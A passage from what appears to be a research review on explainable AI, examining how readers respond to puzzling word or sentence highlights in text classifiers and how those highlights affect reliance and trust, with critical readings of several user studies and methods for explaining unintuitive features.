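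Stumpf and colleagues also tested understanding directly by giving the students a new email and asking which folder the system would choose. Nearly everyone answered correctly with the rule and keyword explanations, but only four of the 13 did with the explanations that used similar emails. A test like this can identify people who wrongly think they understand an explanation and so would have no reason to mention a problem in an interview.

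The coding was also easier to check than in the 2023 interviews, because two researchers coded the same sample of remarks and reached 81% agreement on the main set of codes. But the study counted remarks, and one confused student could have made many of them, so the 41 remarks expressing confusion can't be compared with the ten participants who lost trust.

People who are thinking aloud seldom comment on things they pay no attention to, which makes the method less useful for studying ignored explanations. A student who says nothing about a keyword may have ignored it or may have found it too obvious to mention. An interviewer can ask the student which it was, but only afterwards.

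Asking people to correct an explanation produces a record that doesn't depend on what they happen to say. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, some participants named the three words they thought most useful for deciding whether an email was about hockey or baseball. When the model was about 95% accurate, 52% of the words named by people who had seen its words highlighted matched the model's own, compared with 40% for people who hadn't. The difference suggests that people paid attention to the highlights. A high match alone isn't evidence that anyone read them, because people often picked the same words as the model without seeing any highlights.

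An evaluator could combine these methods in a single test of the claim about puzzling highlights. A separate group of readers would first judge which highlights make sense. Participants would then classify articles with a mix of clear and puzzling highlights. Immediately after some decisions, the evaluator would ask whether they had looked at the coloured sentence, why they thought it was coloured, and whether it had affected their answer. If participants looked at both kinds equally often but disregarded the puzzling ones more, incomprehension would be the likely reason. If they skipped both kinds whenever they were already sure of the answer, the effort of reading would be a better explanation. The questions could make people pay more attention to later highlights, so the evaluator should ask them after only a few randomly chosen articles and compare the results with those of a group that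 isn't asked until the end.

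## Effects on reliance and trust

Users may ignore a puzzling highlight, count it against the label, or invent a reason for it. These responses affect reliance in different ways, and the trust that users report doesn't always match their decisions.

### What readers fall back on

Readers who ignore a highlight still have to click "yes" or "no". If they go back to the text, they can make the same mistakes as they would with a plain interface. An evaluator would count these mistakes as overreliance, even if the classifier didn't influence the readers.

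Other readers rely on the confidence value, which does little to help them reject a label. The interfaces show only labels with more than 50% confidence, so a reader who uses the value to accept every label that is probably right will accept them all. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that confidence values changed people's beliefs about a model's accuracy, but that their willingness to follow the model generally depended more on the accuracy they had been told about or had seen. Users of a search service often have neither kind of information, so the confidence value may matter more to them.

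People acting out of habit mostly agree with the AI. Participants in the film study accepted about two thirds of the wrong genres when they had no aids. In the student dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, where many people barely looked at the explanations, people's choices were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion. The AI was right about 73% of the students, so people would have done about as well by copying every suggestion. Skipping the explanations did little harm to their accuracy on average, but a person who copies every suggestion catches none of the AI's mistakes.

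If the modest benefit of highlights in the film study is typical, users who ignore highlights lose only that benefit. The other responses to highlights can leave users worse off than having none.

### Taking the highlight as a sign of error

In the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, people overrode predictions when they found fault with the explanation, but also when they already had a strong answer of their own or suspected that the AI would handle the case badly.

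Participants looked for faults in the explanations but still relied too much on the AI. Explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed didn't make participants more accurate than they were without AI, and led them to follow more of its wrong predictions. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, since most of the 26 participants had used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Thinking aloud may have made them engage more with the explanations than they normally would.

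Chen and colleagues draw on a theoretical framework that helps explain the problem. A highlight shows how the model used a feature, but to spot an error the reader must also know how the feature should count. Most readers know that for the film about the insurance agent, but not for unintuitive features such as "fit" in reviews of car parts.

Whether readers should reject labels with puzzling highlights depends on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose these highlights appear on 60% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones, and a reader rejects every label that has them. If 500 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the reader rejects 300 wrong labels and 100 right ones, so three out of four rejections are justified. If only 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the reader rejects 60 wrong labels and 180 right ones, so three out of four rejections are mistakes.

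More generally, a puzzling highlight is a good reason to reject a label only if

b/a > q/(1 − q)

where b is the share of wrong labels with puzzling highlights, a is the share of right labels with them, and q is the share of all labels that are right. When half the labels are right, puzzling highlights only have to be more common on wrong labels than on right ones. When 90% are right, they have to be more than nine times as common. Laboratory studies in which half the labels are wrong therefore make this strategy look better than it would be with an accurate classifier, and unintuitive features make it worse by increasing a.

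### Inventing a reason

Users who invent a reason for a meaningless highlight can come to see it as support for the label. For example, someone who sees a highlighted sentence about recording interviews might decide that the researchers must have been recording causes of death, and accept the label "mortality" with more confidence.

In the main experiment by Schuff and colleagues, people gave 7,500 ratings of the importance of randomly coloured words but never had to accept or reject a prediction. The study therefore shows that people misread highlights, but not that misreading them makes people rely too much on the system.

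One of its results does suggest how that could happen. People gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, even though the colours were random. They seem to have assumed that the model relied on the same words they would have. A reader who makes the same assumption about a document classifier will think its label has a better basis than it does, and may trust the label more as a result.

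Word length also affected people's ratings in a German fact-checking task and in an English one where the colours came from a real attribution method, so the misreading wasn't limited to random colours. But a direct test of overreliance would need to show people wrong labels, ask them why each sentence was coloured, and check whether those who invented a reason accepted more of the wrong labels.

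### Reading only the highlighted text

Readers can also rely too heavily on the highlights. Some participants in the medical study read nothing else. Because the highlights leave out evidence against the label, these readers may see a stronger case for it than the full text supports.

A study of toxic comments is consistent with this kind of reading but doesn't establish it. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether others would consider a comment toxic. They varied whether people saw a model's prediction and whether relevant words and phrases were highlighted. Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on agreement with the model, but they made the task less demanding and somewhat changed which mistakes people made.

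If people skimmed the unhighlighted words, we would expect less effort and different mistakes. We might see the same result if they read everything but found the important passages sooner. An evaluator could tell which is happening by putting the decisive sentence outside the highlights in some documents. If people miss that sentence more often than they do without highlights, the highlights are drawing them away from the rest of the text.

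### A test of nonsensical highlights

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) provides the most detailed early evidence on trust. The researchers recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable answers. Participants played the administrator of a company's social media channel for teenagers and young adults. They first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive without help, then sorted 15 tweets described as "very similar" while seeing a classifier's predictions. The two sets were the same, so the researchers could see which answers changed.

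Each participant saw one of three classifiers. A neural network classified about 97% of tweets correctly in testing. A logistic regression, which the researchers had weakened by rounding every weight to +1 or −1, classified about 76% correctly. A copy of the neural network trained on reversed labels classified about 3% correctly. The tweets had no highlights, highlights on four words that had influenced the prediction, or highlights on four random words, which made nine conditions in total.

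The researchers checked the highlights by deleting all the other words and running the classifiers again. The four influential words reproduced the original prediction at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for the random words.

Afterwards, participants answered a 19-item questionnaire about trust, scored from 1 to 5. Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the exact averages:

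| Classifier accuracy | No highlights | Truthful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.21 |
| 3% | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.95 |

Highlights didn't raise reported trust in any of the classifiers. Random highlights lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy by 0.42 points. Without highlights, reducing accuracy from 97% to 76% lowered trust by slightly less, 0.37 points. Random highlights also lowered people's average rating of how well they understood the 76% classifier, from 3.70 with no explanation to 2.94.

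Even truthful highlights lowered trust in the 97%-accurate classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the predictions alone matched people's expectations, but the highlights revealed statistical reasoning they didn't expect.

The results for the classifier with 3% accuracy are weak evidence about real systems. Its answers were almost always the opposite of the accurate classifier's, so a participant who noticed this could have done very well by reversing them. Participants nevertheless rated it as much less predictable than the accurate classifier.

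### The conflict between reported trust and behaviour

Papenmeier and colleagues also measured trust through behaviour, by counting how often people changed a right answer to the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% classifier, people did this in 36% of the possible cases when they saw truthful highlights, 17% when they saw random highlights and 6% when they saw none. The group that saw no highlights reported the most trust but was the least likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes.

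The researchers suggest that people followed the classifier without much thought while sorting tweets, and reflected on their trust only when they reached the questionnaire. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more likely to grant a small request if it came with a reason, even an empty one. Highlights might similarly make a prediction more persuasive to someone who isn't paying close attention.

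The counts in the thesis are too small to support much of an explanation. The classifier was so accurate that many participants never saw it make a mistake. Of the 14 people who saw a mistake with truthful highlights, four followed it. Of the 23 who saw one without highlights, one did. The paper reports this difference as significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 before correcting for multiple comparisons. Papenmeier also urges caution about these results.

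With the 76%-accurate classifier, which made three or four mistakes per participant, the conflict largely disappeared. People followed 11% to 13% of its mistakes, whatever the interface showed them.

Other figures in the thesis are more useful for judging the effect of puzzling highlights because they rest on more answers. Sometimes a participant's first answer was wrong and the classifier's was right, so following it would have helped. For the 97% and 76% classifiers combined, the thesis's percentages imply the following counts:

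| What people saw | Switched to the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 51 of 165 cases | 31% |
| Truthful highlights | 54 of 175 cases | 31% |
| Random highlights | 39 of 184 cases | 21% |

The gap of about 10 points between random highlights and no highlights is roughly twice its standard error. Random highlights also seem to have made people doubt answers that matched the 76% classifier's prediction. Participants abandoned a correct answer that matched the prediction in 12 of 263 cases with random highlights, compared with 2 of 281 without highlights. These calculations treat every answer as independent, but a few erratic participants could have made many of the changes.

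The differences between these groups suggest that some people, instead of ignoring the random words, took them as a reason to doubt the classifier and rejected help they needed. They may also have caught a few more of its mistakes, but the counts (3 of 23 with random highlights and 1 of 26 with none) are too small to tell. Four coloured words are hard to overlook in a tweet of about 15 words, so people might more easily ignore a puzzling sentence in a long abstract.

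### Distrust despite visible accuracy

People can underestimate a system that gives strange explanations even when they can see how often it is right. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked participants to review 40 images that a simulated classifier had labeled as cats or dogs. The labels were right either 95% or 70% of the time. Each participant saw either boxes around telling features such as ears and snouts, boxes around background or nondescript fur, or no boxes.

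Participants who saw the meaningless boxes significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. They could tell a cat from a dog without an explanation, so they could have ignored the boxes and counted the mistakes, but the boxes affected their opinion of the whole system. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and tested them on other people first, to make sure that the meaningful ones clearly made more sense than the meaningless ones. Real explanations are usually more mixed, so their effect on trust may be weaker.

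Trust also depends on whether people can do anything about a bad explanation. In the email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, 180 people tested a weak classifier with about 76% accuracy, and another 180 tested one with about 95%. Some saw the three most influential words in each email highlighted, and others saw no highlights. Within each of these groups, some could correct the predicted topic, some could suggest better words, and some could give no feedback.

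With the weak classifier, highlights increased frustration and reduced trust, while being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. About 73% of people who saw highlights but couldn't give feedback expected to find the classifier frustrating to use, compared with 50% of those who had neither highlights nor feedback. The classifier didn't learn from feedback during the task, so the improvement came from being able to respond, not from better predictions. People were less frustrated with the stronger classifier, but trust was lower when they were asked to suggest words without being shown the classifier's own words.

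These results only partly agree with Papenmeier's. Truthful highlights lowered trust in the weaker email classifier but not in the 76%-accurate tweet classifier, although the two classifiers were similarly accurate. This may be because the weaker email classifier, which Smith-Renner and colleagues trained on only 16 emails, relied on words that had little to do with hockey or baseball. The tweet classifier had learned from thousands of tweets, and its highlighted words may have looked more sensible. If so, trust depends on how sensible the highlighted words look as well as on whether the highlights are truthful.

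### Highlights on misinformation

The 2019 and 2020 experiments showed that odd explanations can reduce trust, but they mostly measured what people thought of a system. Yao's master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (July 2026), gives a clearer account of what people did when the system was wrong. Yao asked 70 people to judge whether 25 short news items were true or fake. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw one of five interfaces, and then answered again.

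One interface showed no AI advice, and a second showed only the AI's answer and its score. A third also highlighted individual words, using different colours for evidence of truth and of fakery. A fourth revealed the highlights three at a time, and a fifth did the same with a warning that the AI might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events. Every participant used all five interfaces, and the news items rotated among them. Yao chose the 25 items so that the AI was wrong about 10 of them.

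| Interface | Ended with the AI's wrong answer | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Ended with the AI's right answer | Average rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | Median time on the advice screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 60.7% | 32.1% | 91.4% | 5.1 | 2.6 s |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 32.9% | 91.0% | 8.1 | 4.0 s |
| Highlights in steps | 58.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 10.3 | 7.8 s |
| Steps and warning | 52.1% | 27.1% | 87.6% | 4.6 | 8.8 s |

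Ordinary highlights made almost no difference to how often people ended with the AI's wrong answer, which happened in 86 of 140 cases with highlights and 85 of 140 without. People spent only 1.4 seconds longer on the screen when it had highlights, which is very little time to read the coloured words and think about them. We would expect these results if many people glanced at the highlights and ignored them. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in wrong answers extends about 11 percentage points either way, so a moderate benefit or harm is also possible.

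The highlights may still have reassured people, even if they did not work out why the words were coloured. Confidence rose by three points more with highlights than without, while accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.0%. The difference in confidence may be due to chance, but in the medical study, too, confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

Asking for an answer before showing the advice made it possible to separate people's own mistakes from reliance on the AI. In 40 of the 86 cases with highlights, people had already chosen the wrong answer before they saw any advice. In the other 100 cases where the AI was wrong, their first answer was right, and they gave it up 46 times. Recording only final answers would have made reliance on the AI look much higher.

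Revealing the highlights in steps seemed to reduce switching to wrong answers, and adding the warning seemed to reduce the share of people who ended with wrong answers. But people who saw the warning also ended with fewer of the AI's right answers. None of the planned comparisons between these interfaces was statistically significant. The stepped versions also kept people on the screen longer, and the extra time may have mattered more than the order of the highlights. The study's design partly explains the fall in accuracy, because people started with about 74% of their answers right and then received advice that was right only 60% of the time.

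Yao found no clear benefit from highlighted words, as did Carton and colleagues in their toxicity study. Yao also found that readers can become more confident in their answers even when the highlights don't change their decisions.

### Whether fluent explanations lead to false trust

Language models can replace a puzzling highlight with a paragraph that sounds reasonable. Readers may be less likely to ignore the paragraph, but they may also accept more wrong answers. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants changed their minds more often after a text explanation than after highlights, though this alone doesn't show that the changes were mistakes.

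In a May 2026 study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave 125 people with a high-school education difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw a language model's answers to eight problems, four of them wrong, and had to decide which to accept. Participants earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement.

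The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. Others saw its reasoning trace, which is the working text the model generates before it answers, or a summary of that trace. The remaining groups saw an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it, which another model had written afterwards. The study defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

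false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this very well. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged.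 The gap between these two acceptance rates was 21 points with traces, the same as with two-sided arguments, and only 6 points with no explanation.

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, and the two-sided arguments lowered it by about 7. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so even a difference of 13 points could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that fluent explanations increase overreliance on average, or that two-sided arguments reduce it.

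The stronger evidence of false trust comes from dividing the answers by whether people found the explanation helpful. Participants rated whether each one had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 56.5% of the traces helpful, and the published percentages make it possible to work out how they treated right and wrong answers in each group:

| Reasoning trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
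|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Rated unhelpful | 53% | 22% |

When the trace made sense to people, they accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right from wrong. When it didn't, they became suspicious and were much better at spotting mistakes, but they also rejected almost half of the right answers. This difference doesn't show up in the average across all traces, because people accepted more when traces were convincing and less when they weren't, and the two effects offset each other.

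People seem to have counted unhelpful traces against the answers instead of ignoring them. They accepted only 36% of the answers that came with such traces. If they had ignored the traces, we might expect them to accept about 57%, like the group with no explanation. Wrong answers don't account for most of the difference, since about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, only slightly more than in the whole set.

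The ratings can't prove that an explanation's clarity affects whether people accept an answer, because participants judged the answer before they rated the explanation. Someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong might have rated its explanation unhelpful for that reason. A better test would randomly assign clear or confusing explanations to the same answers and compare how often people accept those answers.

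The exam problems were also much harder to check than most document labels. According to Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), an explanation is unlikely to increase trust when users can easily tell right outputs from wrong ones, but may increase it when they are unsure. Someone deciding whether a film is about crime can check the explanation against the plot, but someone who doesn't know what plasma is may have to trust a fluent paragraph about hematology without being able to check it.

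*To Believe or Not To Believe* showed that having the text on the screen does not fully protect users from error. A team that replaces puzzling highlights with written reasons should therefore measure how many wrong labels users accept, especially among those who say the reasons are clear.

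## Explaining why the highlighted text matters

Designers can keep a puzzling highlight and add the missing reason next to it. This leaves the classifier unchanged, but the designers need to know the reason first. Qu and colleagues (2024) automated the search for reasons by looking in the training data for phrases containing the puzzling word. They worked with single words from Amazon reviews, which are easier to study than whole sentences from medical abstracts.

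### How "problems" became a good sign

The researchers chose five product categories, including automotive and pet supplies, and trained a classifier for each on 200,000 reviews, half with five stars and half with one. These were logistic regressions, like the classifiers behind the North Carolina highlights. Each reached an F1 of at least 0.90 on 10,000 other reviews, so poor training alone can't explain their odd weights.

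"Problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The classifier counts "problems" on its own instead of reading the whole phrase as a person would. It also leaves out very common words, and standard lists of these include "no". Complaints contain the word too, as in "problems with", but not often enough to make its weight negative.

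It is harder to show why the word "fit" predicts a negative review. A phrase from a complaint can illustrate a part that didn't fit, but no phrase can show that satisfied buyers didn't mention fit.

Whether a word counts as positive or negative can also depend on the product. "Minutes" is a good sign in automotive reviews, where parts install "in minutes", and a bad one in pet supplies, where products break within minutes. A reader who has learned how the word affects one classifier may therefore misjudge its effect on another.

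### Finding the words that need explaining

Most of the influential words, such as "great" and "terrible", need no explanation. To find those that do, the researchers took the 200 words with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest in each category. They then used BART to estimate whether people would expect each word to be positive or negative. BART is a language model that can estimate how likely one text is to follow from another, and it had no training examples for this task.

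BART's estimate runs from 0 (clearly negative) to 1 (clearly positive). A word is paradoxical if the classifier gives it a strong positive weight but the estimate is below 0.2, as with "problems", or if the classifier gives it a strong negative weight but the estimate is above 0.8, as with "fit". If the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.8, people probably have no firm expectation about the word, so it may puzzle them whether the classifier counts it as positive or negative.

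To check these estimates, the researchers had 300 people each judge ten words as positive, negative or "not sure". Five people judged each of the 600 words, and their combined answers had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's estimates.

That is a strong result, though the choice of words helped. The researchers deliberately included words from the whole range, and people easily agree about "great" and "terrible". Agreement could be much weaker for words in the middle. A designer would also want to know how many of the flagged words puzzle people, and how many puzzling words BART misses.

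The method may work less well for medical topics. A language model probably connects "plasma" with hematology, so it would treat the word as self-explanatory even though it would puzzle some readers.

### How the phrase search works

For a given word and sentiment, say "problems" and positive, the search has four steps:

1. Collect every positive training review that contains "problems".
2. In each review, start from the word and add neighbouring words on the left and right, up to five on each side.
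3. Have BART estimate how likely each phrase is to convey a positive sentiment, and keep the shortest phrase that scores above 0.8. If none does, the review contributes nothing.
4. Pick the most frequent of the phrases kept, then keep adding others that are frequent but differ in meaning from those already picked.

Suppose a review contains "installed it last week and had no problems". BART might score "problems" at 0.04 and "no problems" at 0.92, so the search would keep "no problems" and stop.

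The last step stops the list from filling up with near-copies. It is based on a method called maximal marginal relevance, which in this setting would score each remaining phrase p roughly as follows:

score(p) = λ × frequency(p) − (1 − λ) × similarity(p)

Here similarity(p) is the phrase's similarity to the most similar phrase already picked, and λ sets the balance between frequency and variety. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the list already has "no problems". "No more problems", with a frequency of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95, scores −0.075. "Installed without problems", with a frequency and similarity of 0.6, scores 0, so it is added first even though it is less common.

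The search is meant to favour phrases that make sense to a reader, but this is also its main weakness. The classifier never used these phrases, because it counts single words. They show where a weight probably came from, not how the classifier reached its decision. The search can also find sensible phrases for both sentiments. For "minutes" it found "installs in minutes" and "broke within minutes", and a reader who saw only one of these could use it to justify the sentiment it expresses.

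### Testing three kinds of help

The same 300 people then tried to make sense of words that BART had flagged as unintuitive. Each person saw four words, two with positive and two with negative weights. They had to say which sentiment each word conveyed, list situations where reviewers would use it that way, and decide whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

Qu and colleagues divided the participants into six groups of 50. One group had no help. Another saw the label distribution, a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many negative. A third could read 25 positive and 25 negative example reviews, and a fourth saw up to five common phrases for each sentiment, with sample reviews. The last two groups saw the distribution with either the examples or the phrases.

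Without help, people chose the right sentiment 50% of the time. In only 25% of cases did they choose the right sentiment and also accept the word as strong evidence. The table shows where each kind of help produced a significant improvement over having none:

| Help provided | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
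| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Distribution and examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers conclude that combinations worked best. Only the distribution with phrases improved all three results, but the researchers compared each group only with the group that had no help. The table therefore doesn't show that adding phrases to the distribution works better than adding examples.

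The combinations probably worked because each part supplied what the other lacked. The examples were always split 25 to 25, whatever the real balance, so they couldn't show which sentiment was more common. The pie chart showed the balance but gave no reason for it. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes such pairing as a general way to keep people from inferring things that an explanation doesn't convey.

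People who had a combination also rated the system as more understandable, helpful and trustworthy than those with no help did. Everyone saw their own answers beside the classifier's before giving ratings, so people who did well may have rated the system more highly for that reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because people with only the distribution also did better, but their ratings weren't significantly higher. No kind of help made people significantly more confident in their answers.

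The 50% score without help, which the researchers describe as no better than random guessing, could also come from confident mistakes on some words and better results on less paradoxical ones. For example, people who were sure that "problems" is negative would be wrong nearly every time. The difference matters because people who are confidently wrong need a reason to give up their belief, as well as the information that a guesser needs.

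### Accepting a word without knowing why

Someone who sees from the pie chart that 70% of the reviews containing "problems" are positive can choose "positive" and accept the word as evidence without knowing why it suggests a positive review. Consistent with this, people who saw only the distribution were more likely to accept the right words as evidence, but no better at listing situations that would explain them. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept superficially that a model is doing the right thing.

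An evaluator who measured only the first two results would have called the pie chart a success. The correct answer to the question about evidence was also always "yes", because the researchers had included only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse. Any tool that made people more likely to agree would therefore improve the score, even if they understood no more than before.

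Mixing in words that have a high weight only by accident of the training data would fix this, because the right answer would then sometimes be "no". Suppose a tool raises acceptance of genuine cues from 50% to 80%, but also raises acceptance of accidental ones from 50% to 75%. The original test would show a gain of 30 points, even though people had barely improved at telling the two apart.

Listing situations is a better test because people have to supply a reason, though they could still copy a phrase from the screen. The researchers agreed only moderately on which situations were valid (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58), and one of them then judged most of the answers alone. Of the 3,447 situations listed, 3,030 were concrete examples. Only 56 dealt with why a reviewer would mention something at all, which is the reasoning that "fit" requires. One participant reasoned this way about another word,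 writing that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works."

An evaluator could run a stricter test by showing people new text, such as "no problems so far" and "problems from day one", and asking how the classifier counts "problems" in each. The classifier counts the word as positive both times, but someone who had learned from the phrases that "no problems" is praise might say positive for the first and negative for the second, as a person would read them. An explanation can help people understand a highlight and still leave them with the wrong idea of how the classifier works.

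This experiment also had participants judge words without asking them to check the labels on reviews, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught more of the classifier's mistakes.

### Describing a pattern behind the words

The text around a highlighted word doesn't always explain why the word matters. For example, "Chicago" is a strong sign that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake, but the surrounding phrases look ordinary. Qu, Guo and Wang (November 2025) used language models to suggest broader patterns that could explain why such words are predictive in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*

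They trained a classifier on 800 genuine reviews from travellers and 800 fake ones written by crowdworkers. To avoid accidental cues, they split the data ten ways and kept only the 30 words that were strong predictors every time. They gave these words to four language models and asked what patterns might connect them. Combining the answers produced nine patterns. One was that fake reviews often use generic terms and prominent place or brand names; for example, a fake reviewer may repeat a hotel's full name, which includes the city. Another was that genuine reviews refer to landmarks and concrete locations, which would explain why "river" and "Michigan" are signs of a real stay.

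A language model can produce a convincing reason for almost anything, so the researchers tested whether the patterns were useful. They had the same four models classify the reviews with and without the list. Accuracy rose for all four, by about 2 to 4.5 percentage points. They also had one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, suggest patterns without seeing the 30 words, which produced a more striking result:

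| Patterns given to Haiku 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Suggested from its general knowledge | 59.9% |
| Suggested from 60 sample reviews | 62.7% |
| Suggested from the 30 predictive words | 69.6% |

The first two lists of suggestions made the model less accurate than it was with no list. Any of the three might have sounded reasonable beside a highlight, so a designer who generates explanations this way needs to test how each list affects the model's accuracy.

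The test is partly circular, since the words came from the same reviews that the models classified. A fairer test used 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier trained on the Chicago reviews was 74.0% accurate on these using words, 71.7% using patterns, and 77.9% using both. The patterns evidently captured something that applies beyond Chicago, although replacing the words with them reduced accuracy.

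These tests also assess the list as a whole, so one false pattern could go unnoticed among eight good ones. They show that a pattern exists in the reviews, but not that the classifier used it. The original classifier has a weight for "Chicago" but nothing that represents name-dropping. The researchers therefore treat the patterns as hypotheses about the data, not as faithful accounts of the model.

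### What people did with the patterns

Qu, Arguello and Wang had already tested such patterns on 220 people in *Understanding the Effects of Explaining Predictive but Unintuitive Features in Human-XAI Interaction*, presented in June 2025. According to the summary in the November paper by Qu and colleagues, participants who received the patterns were significantly better at detecting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who saw only the predictive words. That makes the patterns useful for teaching, but it is less direct evidence that they help people check a label, because a reader who can see the classifier's answer may use the same pattern to justify accepting it.

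The November paper also describes a small laboratory study that comes closer to the scrutiny task. Eight people judged hotel reviews that came with a predicted label, once with only the predictive words highlighted and once with a pattern attached to each highlighted word. The researchers warned them that the classifier could be wrong and interviewed them afterwards.

The highlighted words alone confused all eight participants. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted." They first tried to work out the reason, and when that failed, they either ignored the highlights or made up an explanation. This supports the claim about ignored highlights more directly than anything in the published 2023 interviews. It also suggests that people can ignore highlights after trying and failing to understand them. But the researchers don't say how many participants ignored the highlights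 and how many made up an explanation, and one person analysed all the interviews. The instructions also told participants to look at the explanation before deciding, so readers elsewhere may give up sooner or not try at all.

With the patterns, seven of the eight accepted some explanations and rejected others, depending on whether the explanations matched their own rules of thumb. The researchers see this as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how much the system deserves, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Accepting patterns that match your beliefs improves decisions only if those beliefs are right, and the paper cites research showing that untrained people are poor at spotting deception.

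### When readers prefer a written reason

A larger study found a clear preference between explanation formats. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each with two explanations of why it was classified as real or fake. One explanation coloured the influential words, and the other was a short written list of reasons. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (writing much better).

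People preferred the written reasons on every measure, with averages from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. The six measures are better understood as one general preference because the answers were so closely correlated (0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, for example). The analysis treated each person's six comparisons as independent, but the preference is so large that it would be significant even with one result per person.

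In their comments, participants often called the highlighting confusing or arbitrary. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", and others suggested annotations or fewer highlighted words. A small minority liked the highlighting because it was quick to read. Some participants found the written reasons wordy or repetitive, and several proposed combining short reasons with a few highlights.

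The study doesn't show that adding notes to highlights would help, because the notes weren't about the highlights. The highlighted words came from one classifier, while ChatGPT wrote the notes and classified each review itself. The formatting also made the comparison uneven. In the paper's example, the highlighted review has lost its capitals and punctuation and appears as a single block, which would make any explanation harder to follow.

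Naveed and colleagues measured only what participants thought of the explanations. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not test whether its explanations would persuade people of a wrong answer. This matters because the researchers had prompted ChatGPT to be "convincing" and "trustworthy". In the example, ChatGPT confidently called a review contradictory because the writer had bought the product for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. That is a weak reason, since people do buy the same toy twice.

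The reasons themselves may also be wrong. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then built the answers into ChatGPT's instructions. Several of those interviewed distrusted long, detailed reviews and trusted short, plain ones. In the hotel reviews, however, genuine guests described specific features of the room. The two studies covered different products and different kinds of fakes, so both could be right. But explanations built from what readers already believe will seem sensible to them even where those beliefs are mistaken. One of the ten had already learned that fake reviews are not necessarily "long and polished".

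### Training the system on passages people would choose

Instead of explaining odd highlights, a designer can try to prevent them. One way is to have people mark the passages that justify a label and use these as training data. The training then has two goals, which it balances by minimising a total such as:

total error = label error + λ × highlight error

The label error is high when the classifier gets the category wrong, and the highlight error is high when it relies on different passages from the ones people marked as their reasons. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger λ gives more weight to the human reasons.

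The drawback depends on what the training changes. If it changes the classifier itself, the highlights can make sense to people and still show what the classifier uses, but the classifier has to stop using cues that people wouldn't choose. Hardly anyone would mark "Chicago" as a reason to call a review fake, although it was among the best predictors. In the 2024 study by Qu and colleagues, removing any one of the puzzling words shown to participants made the classifier significantly worse. The loss from a single word may be tiny, since even a small drop can be statistically significant on a large test set, but a classifier might have to stop using many such words.

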